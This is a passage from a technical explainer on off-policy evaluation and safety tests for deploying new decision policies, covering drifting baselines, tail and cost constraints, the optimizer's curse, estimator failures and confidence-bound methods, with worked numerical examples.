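where ρₖ is the share of the log that policy k produced. Analysts can divide by this mixture instead of by the probability under the policy that made the particular decision. If the old policy shows playlist B with probability 0.01 and the current one with probability 0.5, the mixture probability in the example is 0.108. For a candidate that always shows B, each old showing of B then counts about 9 times instead of 100. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, cite earlier proofs that, for fixed shares, weighting by the mixture never gives a larger variance. The method assumes that the same kinds of users visited under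 every policy and responded to each action in the same way, which is doubtful if the old policy ran a year earlier.

### Baselines that drift

A policy's value can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose everyone listens to more music in December, and the current policy's streaming rate rises from 0.32 in November to 0.40. A candidate that scores 0.35 in December beats the November threshold but is worse than the current policy. A fair comparison measures both policies over the same future period.

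Chandak and colleagues therefore treat the baseline's future value as unknown too. They estimate how each policy would have performed at each point in the past, fit a trend to those estimates and extend it forward. Their test accepts a candidate only if the lower bound on its future value exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound may fail with probability at most α/2, which keeps the total risk within α. The guarantee requires a smooth trend, so it doesn't hold if there is a sudden break, such as an upgrade to a robot's sensors.

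Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use recurring patterns to estimate a policy's value at a future date. Their method relies mainly on logged entries that share a feature with that date, such as the day of the week or the season. To predict a Sunday from a log that covers all days equally, it gives Sunday entries a weight of seven and all others a weight of zero. A reward model then adjusts for differences between past Sundays and the coming one. This makes the estimate noisier, because the weighted part uses only a seventh of the observed rewards.

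When drift changes the values of both policies by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, so the estimated difference is more trustworthy than the forecast of either value. This no longer holds if tastes shift towards actions that only one of the policies favours.

### Tails, guardrails and cost limits

Average return may be the wrong quantity to put a threshold on, because it can hide harm to some users. Requiring J_g(π) ≥ J_g(π_b) for each group of users g would reveal harm to a group as a whole. But a group with a tenth of the users has a standard error about three times as large as the full population's, so separate thresholds soon become impossible to check as groups get smaller.

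A common measure of rare bad outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction α of sequences. Suppose the baseline always returns 10, and a candidate returns 12 in 95% of sequences and −10 in the other 5%. The candidate's average is 10.9, so it passes the usual threshold. In its worst tenth of sequences, half return −10 and half return 12, so its CVaR at 10% is 1, compared with 10 for the baseline.

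To get CVaR from a log, Kiyohara and colleagues in the SCOPE-RL paper first use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a sequence's total return G is at most m:

F̂(m) = mean[ W_{T−1} × 1{ G ≤ m } ],

where W_{T−1} is the weight of the full sequence. Noisy weights can push this "probability" above 1, so the software caps it. Capping does not fix the shortage of data in the tail. If the disasters follow an action that the behaviour policy takes in 1% of sequences, a log of 1,000 sequences contains about ten relevant cases. A policy's tail is usually much harder to estimate than its mean, and an operator who sets a tail threshold should expect to reject more candidates for lack of evidence.

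Each guardrail metric needs its own threshold for how much loss is allowed. In a two-week test on a short-video platform with 14.8 million users, Jeunen and Ustimenko estimated that a new policy changed retention by between −0.04% and +0.06%. The policy would pass a guardrail that allows a 0.05% drop, but even with that many users, the test could not rule out a smaller drop. Adding guardrails also increases false alarms. With ten independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless policy triggers at least one alarm 40% of the time.

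When a harm such as accidents is measured in its own unit, the operator can limit it separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. The requirement is J_c(π) ≤ b, where J_c is the expected total cost and b is an externally set budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used budgets of 20 or 25 on fifteen simulated control tasks. On one of them, a running robot, a policy trained to copy the entire log earned a reward of 2,596 at a cost of 106, more than five times the budget of 20. A policy trained on a safer selection of the log earned 2,124 at a cost of 3. A threshold of 95% of the first policy's reward would reject the second policy, even though it was the only one of the two within budget.

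Haroon and Fleming certify the training data. They check whether each of 200 randomly chosen sequences went over budget, then guarantee with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selected sequences did. If no selection meets that target, the procedure issues no certificate. It issued certificates on four of the fifteen tasks, although the trained policies stayed within budget on twelve. The policy's own cost has no guaranteed limit, so the operator still has to evaluate the policy separately. A policy can also meet a budget for expected cost but far exceed it in some sequences. For example, a policy with a cost of zero in 19 of 20 sequences and 400 in the last one averages exactly 20, which meets a budget of 20.

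### Fixing the threshold in advance

The threshold has to be set before anyone sees the candidates' estimates. Suppose it is the baseline's value, 0.32, and a candidate has a true value of 0.30 and an estimate with a standard error of 0.01. The estimate will reach 0.32 only 2.3% of the time. But if the team lowers the threshold to 95% of the baseline, or 0.304, whenever the estimate falls short of 0.32, it will accept the candidate 34% of the time, even though the candidate's true value is below both thresholds. Reporting the risk as 2.3% would then understate it fifteenfold. Choosing the metric, the user group or the tail share after seeing the estimates also understates the risk.

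The operator can fix a formula instead of a number. For example, "95% of the current policy's value in the same week" is a valid threshold even though nobody knows the value yet. The operator can also validly try several thresholds by fixing the list in advance, testing them in order and stopping at the first failure. Haroon and Fleming do this with cut-offs for selecting data, which they fix before drawing their 200 sequences. For a policy, the operator could test whether a candidate reaches 90% of the baseline, then 95%, then 100%, each at error level δ, and claim the last level passed. The probability of a false claim is still at most δ, because a false claim requires wrongly passing the first level that the candidate truly misses.

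## Why do policies that look better in the logs turn out worse?

An operator who deploys the candidate with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. This happens even if the threshold was fixed in advance and every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions of any kind. In off-policy selection, extreme importance weights, incorrect reward models and actions missing from the log can cause further problems.

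### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose ten candidates are all truly 1 unit worse than the behaviour policy, whose value the operator knows exactly. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate looks better than the behaviour policy if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that at least one of the ten looks better is

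1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ = 0.82.

The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the top candidate looks 0.54 better than the behaviour policy on average, although it is actually 1 worse. An operator who deploys the top candidate whenever it looks better than the behaviour policy would commit a violation on 82% of logs. The highest error averages 0.85 with three candidates and about 3.2 with 1,000.

The effect doesn't depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let π̂ be the candidate with the highest estimate and π* the one with the highest true value. Then

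Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*).

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than π*, and the second because no candidate has a higher estimate than π̂. The right-hand side averages to zero over possible logs because the estimates are unbiased and π* does not depend on the log. So the left-hand side, which is the chosen policy's overestimate, cannot be negative on average.

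The overestimate is smaller when the candidates' true values are far apart. The next table shows this for three candidates with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. Its numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error made the overestimates in the original paper too small.

| Gap between neighbouring values | Winner's average overestimate | Chance that the best candidate wins |
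|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

### Errors that candidates share

Estimates from the same log share errors, for example when the logged users happen to be unusually enthusiastic. The next table uses the same ten bad candidates and varies the correlation between the errors in their estimates.

| Correlation | Chance that at least one looks better | Apparent winner's average lead | Average number that look better |
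|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 30% | −0.51 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 | 1.6 |

Shared errors make it less likely that any bad policy will look better than the policy that produced the data. They don't change the average number of bad policies that look better, because each candidate still has a 16% chance. If the errors are perfectly shared, all ten candidates look better on 16% of logs and none do on the rest. An operator who tests several policies at once then usually has no violations, but occasionally every policy tested is a violation.

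Errors can also go in opposite directions. If playlist B appears too often in the log, the importance-weighted estimates rise for candidates that favour B and fall for those that favour A, which makes the winner's overestimate larger. But an error that raises a candidate's estimate and the behaviour policy's estimate equally does no harm if the operator directly estimates the difference between the two policies, as Jeunen and Ustimenko recommend.

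### Searching through many policies

Training searches through a huge number of policies, so the chosen policy's score on the training data overstates how well it performs. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports this problem even for a doubly robust estimator. Refitting only the reward model on separate data doesn't remove the cause, because the policy still favours cases whose scores were inflated by noise. The policy has to be evaluated on data that wasn't used to train it.

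A policy can look better than it is when the operator compares many policies on the same evaluation data, even if none of them were trained on that data. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tried 1,000 settings of a learning algorithm in simulation. They trained a policy with each setting on 1,000 logged records and scored it by importance weighting on another 1,000. The search started from the behaviour policy and replaced it only when another policy scored higher. When the behaviour policy was near-optimal, the search ended with a policy that scored substantially higher but performed significantly worse. With a weaker behaviour policy, the scores rose a lot but the true value did not improve.

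An adaptive search can make this worse. Saito and Nomura also compared random search with a method that concentrates on settings similar to those that have scored well. The adaptive method found higher scores, but when the data came from the near-optimal behaviour policy, its final policy was worse than random search's. It had tried more settings with greatly inflated scores.

### When a few sequences decide the ranking

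Selection does more damage when the estimates are noisy, and in long sequences importance weights can make them extremely noisy. Jiang and Xie bound the error of importance sampling, up to a constant factor, by

V_max √( Cᵀ log(1/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible return, C the largest one-step weight, T the number of steps and n the number of logged sequences. The number of sequences needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to Cᵀ. In the earlier 20-step example, C is 2 and Cᵀ is about a million, but with C at 1.1 it would be only about 7. Only candidates that stay very close to the behaviour policy escape the problem.

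Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the reward comes at the end. The behaviour policy picks actions at random and has a value of 10. A candidate always follows one fixed sequence of actions and always earns 8. Each logged sequence matches the candidate's with probability 1/1,024, and a match gets a weight of 1,024. With 1,000 logged sequences, the candidate's estimate depends entirely on the number of matches:

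| Matches | Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 8.2 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 16.4 | 18.0% |
| 3 or more | at least 24.6 | 7.6% |

The estimate is unbiased, but two chance matches are enough to make this bad policy look far better than the behaviour policy. With ten such candidates, each with its own fixed sequence, in about 95% of logs at least one candidate gets two or more matches. Self-normalising would solve the problem here because every match earns exactly 8. In most real tasks returns vary, so a self-normalised estimate would average the returns of just one or two lucky or unlucky sequences.

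### How an unbiased estimator can favour the worse policy

An unbiased estimator can rank two policies wrongly more than half the time. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to pick the best policy as any other policy. They show that importance sampling, though unbiased, can be unfair.

The basic reason is that an unbiased estimate can still rank the worse policy higher most of the time, even without weights. Suppose one policy always earns 0.3, and another earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher value, 0.4, but a single trial of each favours the first 60% of the time. An unbiased estimate is guaranteed to be right only on average over many logs, and a few very high estimates can balance many low ones. The operator has only one log, which will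 then probably give a low estimate.

Importance weights can make the worse policy look better in the logs even when the better policy performs well almost every time. In one example by Doroudi and colleagues, an agent moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. A step left earns 1 and sends the agent back to the start. A step right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last position, where every further step right earns 10. The behaviour policy chooses left or right at random. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and earns about 198 in total, while the other goes right 99% of the time and earns about 1,730. With 1,000 logged sequences, the worse policy gets the higher estimate about 60% of the time under importance sampling and about 95% of the time under the self-normalised version.

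Neither candidate's typical behaviour appears in the log. The most left-leaning of the 1,000 sequences usually has about 123 steps left, which earn 123. The most right-leaning has about 123 steps right, but rarely the ten in a row needed to earn the first 10, so its total is only about 90. The self-normalised estimates depend mostly on these two totals, so the worse policy nearly always gets the higher estimate. Plain importance sampling also multiplies each total by its weight, which becomes 99 times as large with each extra step in the direction a candidate usually takes. The candidate with the more extreme sequence therefore tends to get the higher estimate, and each has a roughly even chance of being that candidate. When the two sequences are equally extreme, the worse policy has the advantage because its total is higher.

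Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well only in short sequences. In a second example, half the sequences last two steps and half last 80. Policy X earns a reward at nearly every step of the short ones, and policy Y at nearly every step of the long ones. The true value of X is about 1.4, and that of Y is about 39.6. Over 100 simulated logs, the median importance-sampling estimate was 0.98 for X and 0.01 for Y. Nearly all the long sequences had weights close to zero, so the estimates reflected only the short ones. Doroudi and colleagues warn that this matters for educational games and chat systems, where a bad policy may cause people to leave early.

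Their partial remedy is to make a separate estimate for each sequence length and combine the estimates. This worked well in the second example. In another task, where the policy affected sequence length, it still sometimes favoured the worse policy.

They also give a condition under which importance sampling is certain to be fair. If returns cannot be negative, it is enough that

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ ≤ |J(π₁) − J(π₂)| √( 2n / ln 2 ),

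where w is the largest possible weight under each policy and M the largest possible return. For the two playlists and the candidate that shows B 90% of the time, the largest weights are 1 and 9, the largest return is 1 and the values differ by 0.16, so the condition requires 1,354 visits. The comparison may well be fair with fewer, since the condition is conservative. But it only ensures that the better policy wins at least half the time, which is a very low standard for a deployment decision. In the chain example, the largest weight is about 10⁵⁹, and no real log could meet the condition.

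### Reward models that overrate rare actions

The direct method avoids extreme weights but depends on a model. For one-step decisions, its average estimate is

E[Ĵ] = J(π) + E[ Σₐ π(a|s) R(s,a) ],

where R(s,a) is the model's error for action a in situation s. A model can be accurate on the log as a whole and still have large errors for actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. A candidate that takes those actions often gives the errors much more weight. If the operator chooses candidates by their predicted rewards, the errors that matter will mostly be overestimates.

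Many models use regularisation, which pulls predictions towards a default value when there is little data. Suppose playlist B has 50 streams in 100 showings, and a rarely shown playlist C has one stream in ten. The model adds 20 imaginary showings to each at the log's average rate of 0.32. It then predicts 0.47 for B and 0.25 for C, although the true rates are 0.50 and 0.10. A candidate policy that shows B 40% of the time and C 60% has an estimated value of 0.34, above the behaviour policy's 0.32, but its true value is only 0.26.

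More data would fix that model, but it wouldn't fix a model that has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, then collapses just before the maximum. Suppose the outcome climbs from 0 to 1 as the treatment goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at 1. With unlimited data from randomly assigned treatments, a straight line through the origin fits with a mean squared error of only 0.003. The line predicts the best outcome, 0.995, at the maximum treatment, so a policy chosen using the line would give that treatment, and the true outcome would be 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

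Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, for which published studies had predicted employment gains of 22% to 75%. No assignment rule could do better than random assignment in their simulation, yet the usual model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%. The published gains may still be real, and one of the original teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model. But a large gain predicted by model-based evaluation is weak evidence, because the method can predict one where none exists. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such gains, 53 evaluated their policies with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy.

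The same problem occurs when policies make sequences of decisions. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared learning methods on simulated control tasks and found that the value estimates from training were too high on every task. The overestimates were largest for a method that does not constrain its policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. On some simulated humanoid tasks, that method had the best estimates but performed worst. The two methods that imitate the behaviour policy generally led to good selections.

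### Actions missing from the log

Without common support, a candidate takes some actions that never appear in the log. Suppose a candidate shows playlist B half the time and a new playlist N the other half. B has a streaming rate of 0.5, so the candidate's true value could be anything from 0.25, if nobody streams N, to 0.75, if everybody does. More visits from the same behaviour policy won't narrow this range.

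Each estimator fills in the missing rewards for N with an assumption. Plain importance sampling gives 0.25 on average, as if nobody ever streamed N. The self-normalised version gives about 0.5, as if N were as popular as B. If the true rate for N is 0.05, the candidate's value is 0.275, and the self-normalised estimate would lead to a violation because the baseline's value is 0.32. The direct method uses its model's prediction for N. So does the doubly robust method, because it has no logged rewards for N to correct that prediction.

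Plain importance sampling gives cautious estimates here only because rewards cannot be negative. If the rewards are penalties, written as negative numbers, it gives every new action a reward of zero, which makes a candidate with many new actions look too good.

### A test on 210 policies

In a 2025 paper, Kiyohara and colleagues tested whether off-policy evaluation could catch unsafe policies in a movie recommender. They used seven behaviour policies, from worse than random to near-optimal. Each could choose from 800 films, and another 200 films were new. They trained policies on 30 simulated logs from each behaviour policy, which gave 210 policies for each of the two earlier learning methods, the ordinary one without a safety test and the cautious one.

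They then evaluated each policy on 50,000 fresh records from its behaviour policy. A policy passed if its estimated value exceeded the behaviour policy's average reward. The next table gives the error rates.

| Estimator | Learning method | Unsafe policies accepted | Safe policies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Direct method | Cautious | 100% | 3.7% |
| Importance sampling | Ordinary | 9.6% | 78.0% |
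| Importance sampling | Cautious | 31.9% | 41.7% |
| Doubly robust | Ordinary | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Doubly robust | Cautious | 46.8% | 20.9% |

The direct method failed to detect any unsafe policy and accepted all 210 policies from the ordinary learning method. At least 83 of these were worse than the behaviour policy, since that many fell short of even the 95% threshold in the paper's main experiment. One cause was that the reward model rated new films as highly as familiar ones, even when the new films were much worse.

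Importance sampling rejected nearly all of the ordinary method's policies, safe and unsafe, partly because it cannot count any benefit from new films. It accepted almost a third of the cautious method's unsafe policies. The doubly robust estimator was hardly better than chance on the ordinary method's policies, accepting 81% of the safe ones and 72% of the unsafe ones. It did better on the cautious method's policies, accepting 79% of the safe ones and 47% of the unsafe ones.

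The validation records were separate from the training data, so data reuse doesn't explain these failures. The experiment was a hard case because a fifth of the films were missing from the log. The same estimators would probably do better on a service with few new items and a behaviour policy that tries everything. Kiyohara and colleagues concluded that safety has to be part of training, which led to their Safe OPG method.

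### Overestimates and underestimates

An overestimate causes a violation when it lifts a bad policy above the threshold. If a good policy is underestimated, the operator misses an improvement, but users are no worse off than before. In the chain example, the operator would make a harmful choice if the worse candidate also looked better than the current policy. Doroudi and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the only valuable sequence is the same action 50 times in a row. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, importance sampling would need more than 10¹⁴ logged sequences to choose the better policy even half the time. With fewer sequences, the operator would usually keep the current policy.

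This difference is less clear when the operator always tests a fixed number of policies. In the earlier example with ten candidates, estimator X underestimated only the good policy B, and its top three policies were all good. With k = 4, however, the operator also tests E, whose true value of 9.5 is below the threshold of 10. Underestimating B then causes a violation, because E takes B's place. The operator can avoid this by testing only three policies when no other estimate reaches the threshold.

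Overestimating a policy is also easier to discover than wrongly rejecting a good one. A live test will usually reveal the overestimate, but the users in the test get worse results. If the operator rejects a good policy, there is no live test, so the mistake can go unnoticed indefinitely.

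## How can the risk of a violation be estimated for one policy before it is deployed?

An estimate above the safety threshold J̄ doesn't justify deployment by itself, because it may be high by chance. Analysts therefore usually use the log to compute a lower confidence bound L, which lies below the candidate's true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator deploys the candidate only if L is at least J̄, and otherwise keeps the current policy.

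A bad candidate's true value J(π) is below J̄, so it can pass the test only if L is above J(π). That happens with probability at most δ, the tolerated risk. With the common choice of δ = 5%, the test accepts any given bad policy at most 5% of the time.

Two papers developed this test for policies that make sequences of decisions. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derived a lower bound that can handle very large importance weights. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) used such bounds in an algorithm that returns either a new policy or the message "No solution found".

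### One example, four bounds

Suppose a candidate has an estimated value of 0.55 and the threshold is known to be 0.50. The weighted rewards X = w × r lie between 0 and 10 and have a variance of 1, and δ is 0.05. If the threshold is also an estimate, analysts can use the same formulas to bound the difference between the two policies, replacing X with (w − 1)r. For rewards of 0 or 1, these values never fall below −1, so adding 1 to each makes them non-negative.

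**Hoeffding's inequality** assumes only that the records are independent and that each weighted reward lies between 0 and a known maximum b. The average of n such values exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

L = Ĵ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 records, the margin is 0.12 and L is about 0.43, so the operator rejects the candidate. The margin depends on the largest possible value, not on how much the values vary.

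**The empirical Bernstein inequality** also uses the sample variance s²:

L = Ĵ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The maximum b is now divided by roughly n instead of √n, so it matters much less in a large log. With 10,000 records the two margins are 0.027 and 0.009, so L = 0.514 and the candidate passes. With 1,000 records both margins are about 0.086, and L falls to 0.38.

Even this bound is useless when b is very large. Thomas and colleagues therefore clip the weighted rewards, replacing each X with Y = min(X, c) for some cap c. Since Y is never larger than X, its expected value is at most J(π), so any lower bound on E[Y] is also a lower bound on J(π). Clipping lowers the estimate, but it replaces b in the formula with the smaller c.

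Suppose a few very large weights could raise a weighted reward in the example to 1,000. Without clipping, the last margin grows to 0.86 and L becomes negative. If a cap of 10 lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.54 and leaves a variance of 1, then L is 0.504 and the candidate still passes.

Capping the weights reliably gives a lower bound only if rewards are non-negative. If the rewards are penalties, capping shrinks them and raises the estimate, so the bound may end up above the true value. Thomas and colleagues first rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their bound then stays valid even if the log lacks some of the candidate policy's actions, since the missing rewards count as zero. They also use a twentieth of the log to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, because using the same records for both would make the bound too high.

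**Student's t** assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is approximately normally distributed:

L = Ĵ − t × s / √n,

where t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution, about 1.645 for a large log. This gives 0.534 with 10,000 records and 0.498 with 1,000. The candidate passes in the first case and narrowly fails in the second.

**The bootstrap** estimates the distribution of the average from the log itself. Analysts draw n records at random with replacement, compute their average, and repeat this about 2,000 times. In the simplest version, L is the 5th percentile of these averages. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa, which corrects the percentile for bias and skew. The bootstrap can't be computed from the example's summary numbers because it requires the individual records, but in a log of this size its bound would usually be close to the t bound.

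The last column of the table shows how large the log would have to be for the candidate to pass if the estimate and variance stayed the same.

| Method | L with 1,000 records | L with 10,000 records | Records needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.16 | 0.43 | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.38 | 0.514 | 5,900 |
| Student's t | 0.498 | 0.534 | 1,100 |

The first two guarantees hold for a log of any size. The t and bootstrap guarantees are approximate and generally become accurate only as the log grows. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "semi-safe".

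### The 2015 experiments

The methods differ far more when decisions come in sequences. Each sequence counts as one record, and its weight can be very large. Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds on a simplified Mountain Car task with up to 20 steps. The weighted return could exceed a billion, but the largest among 100,000 logged sequences was about 316. The estimated value was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were as follows:

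| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no clipping | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, clipped | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are uninformative because they are below zero, and no return can be negative. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of observed values and depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible value. It requires all the sequences to come from a single behaviour policy. The best cap for the clipped bound was about 100.

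The same paper tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The current policy earned 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 decisions, and the new one earned 0.086. The clipped bound was 0.077 with 2 million sequences, just above the current policy's result, and 0.0803 with 5 million. The new policy was 12% better, but proving any improvement took 2 million sequences, mainly because users rarely click on advertisements. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a hospital could never collect that much data.

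The algorithm in the policy-improvement paper uses a fifth of the log to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it. Thomas and colleagues ran a version that repeats this process as new data arrive, on a small grid world, on Mountain Car and on another company's advertising data. They set δ at 5% and the threshold at the initial policy's estimated value. The algorithm never returned an unsafe policy on the grid world or the advertising task. On Mountain Car it returned an unsafe policy less than 0.6% of the time, whether it used the clipped bound, Student's t or the bootstrap.

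These rates are so far below 5% partly because the tasks left a lot of room for improvement. A candidate that is much better than the initial policy cannot be a violation, even if its lower bound is wrong. The 5% limit matters for candidates just below the threshold, and the experiments probably contained few of them. The advertising results also average only ten runs, far too few to confirm the limit.

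A separate simulation tested the bounds on a skewed distribution with a known mean. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true mean at most 5% of the time. The clipped bound never exceeded it in 100,000 trials. The t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples, and the rate approached 5% as the samples grew to 2,000 values. The bootstrap's rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. The algorithm needed more data when the bound was more conservative. On Mountain Car, the basic version needed 900 sequences to find an improvement with the clipped bound, while the repeated version with the bootstrap could find one with as few as 50.

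### Newer bounds

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of learning theory, calls OPE with interval estimates "a natural deployment gate". Much of the newer research is aimed at making this gate usable with less data or weaker assumptions.

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, give a bound for one-step decisions that needs no upper limit on the weights and no cap. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's value is higher than some number ν. Each record multiplies the money by

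1 − β + β × X/ν,

where β is the fraction the gambler stakes. If ν is the true value, this factor averages 1, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If betting on the actual log would have made more than 20 units, ν is therefore implausibly low. The lower bound is the smallest ν that the log doesn't rule out in this way.

The method spreads the money over all possible values of β, so the analyst doesn't have to tune β. In the example with 10,000 records, it would give a bound between 0.51 and 0.52, about the same as the empirical Bernstein bound. Unlike that bound, it doesn't require the analyst to know that the weighted rewards never exceed 10.

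Self-normalised estimates can also support a bound. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, relate its width to the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is roughly the number of records from the candidate itself that would be equally informative. In the log of 1,000 visits with two playlists, where the hundred showings of B carry most of the weight, it is only 123. Any analyst can compute this number before choosing a bound. The bound itself requires the behaviour policy's probability for every action in each logged situation, because it simulates other weights that the log might have contained. The proof covers tasks in which exactly one action per situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing.

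Importance weighting is poorly suited to long sequences. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) note in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* that bounds based on it only work with many short, independent sequences and a known behaviour policy. Their method uses the fact that an action's value must equal, on average, its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They consider all value functions in a chosen class that satisfy this condition on the logged data to within a statistical margin. The lower bound is the lowest policy value that any of these functions implies. The method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and the records may depend on one another. However, the guarantee fails if the chosen class doesn't contain the true value function.

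Another approach fills gaps in the log with synthetic sequences from a learned simulator. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that simply adding these sequences to the log can produce a narrow confidence interval that misses the policy's true value. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a policy's true value was −0.56, but the 95% interval from the combined data ran from −0.002 to 0.006. An operator who required a value of at least −0.3 would have confidently accepted this policy.

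The proposed remedy, DR-PPI, resembles doubly robust estimation. It trains the simulator on half of the log, uses it to predict the candidate policy's value, and corrects the simulator's errors by importance weighting on the other half. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results. In repeated runs on four tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, but they were still wide. On the sepsis task, the simulator helped only a little, giving an interval of −1.45 to −0.26, compared with −1.68 to −0.10 for ordinary importance sampling.

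*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) and *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) give intervals for the result of a single future case under the new policy, not for the policy's average result. If a playlist policy leads to a stream in 55% of visits, the 95% lower limit for a single visit is zero, however large the log is. An operator therefore cannot use such an interval to test whether the average reaches J̄, though a doctor could use one to predict the range of outcomes for a single patient.

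### What the 5% means

The guarantee limits how often the test would accept a bad policy across many possible logs, so a policy that has been accepted can still have more than a 5% chance of being bad. Suppose 200 teams each test one candidate, and 180 of the candidates are just below their thresholds. With δ = 5%, the test accepts about 9 of these. If it also accepts half of the 20 good candidates, 9 of the 19 accepted policies (47%) are bad, even though the test met its guarantee.

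To get the probability that a particular policy is bad, analysts need a prior, a description of which values were plausible before they saw the log. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. With 1,000 records, the example's estimate has a standard error of 1/√1,000 = 0.032. The threshold is 1.58 standard errors below the estimate, so under a normal approximation

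P( J(π) < 0.50 | log ) = Φ( (0.50 − 0.55) / 0.032 ) = 0.057,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of a violation is about 6%, slightly more than the tolerated 5%. With 10,000 records it is less than one in a million.

A flat prior often understates the risk of a violation. For example, the operator's past live tests might suggest that new policies have values around 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Combining this prior with the 1,000 records gives a posterior mean of 0.513 and a standard deviation of 0.022, and the probability of a violation rises to 27%. With 10,000 records, the probability drops to less than 0.001%, because the data then outweigh the prior. An operator with a small log should therefore compute the probability under more than one prior.

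A bound's confidence level is also easy to mistake for such a probability. Thomas and colleagues solve their bound for the highest confidence, 1 − δ, at which a policy passes. In the example with 10,000 records, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 99.6%. With 1,000 records it gives zero, although the candidate is more likely to be good than bad under either prior. Zero means only that the bound is too conservative to establish anything with so little data.

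Bayesian analysts have no simple formula for the distribution of possible policy values when decisions come in sequences. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called BayesDICE, which starts from the ratios ρ(s,a) used in marginalised importance sampling. The correct ratios satisfy balance equations, which require the number of arrivals in each situation to match the number that the candidate policy's earlier actions produce. With a finite log, these equations hold only approximately, so many sets of ratios remain plausible.

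BayesDICE trains neural networks to describe the distribution of these plausible ratios. Each draw from the distribution gives one possible policy value,

J⁽ʲ⁾ = mean[ ρ⁽ʲ⁾(s,a) × r ],

with the value here expressed as an average reward per step. If 60 of 1,000 draws are below the threshold, the estimated probability of a violation is 6%. The operator can also compare draws for the candidate and the current policy, and deploy the candidate only if the share of draws in which it is worse is small enough.

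In 200 trials on each of four simulated tasks, BayesDICE's intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. They may not do so on other tasks, and Feng and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods have no guarantees for finite logs. BayesDICE also treats the values of different policies as independent, so the calculated probability that the candidate is worse than the current policy can be wrong when their estimates share errors from the same log.

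### When the real risk exceeds δ

A bound limits the risk of a violation only if its assumptions hold. Some failures of these assumptions shrink as the log grows, while others remain or become harder to notice.

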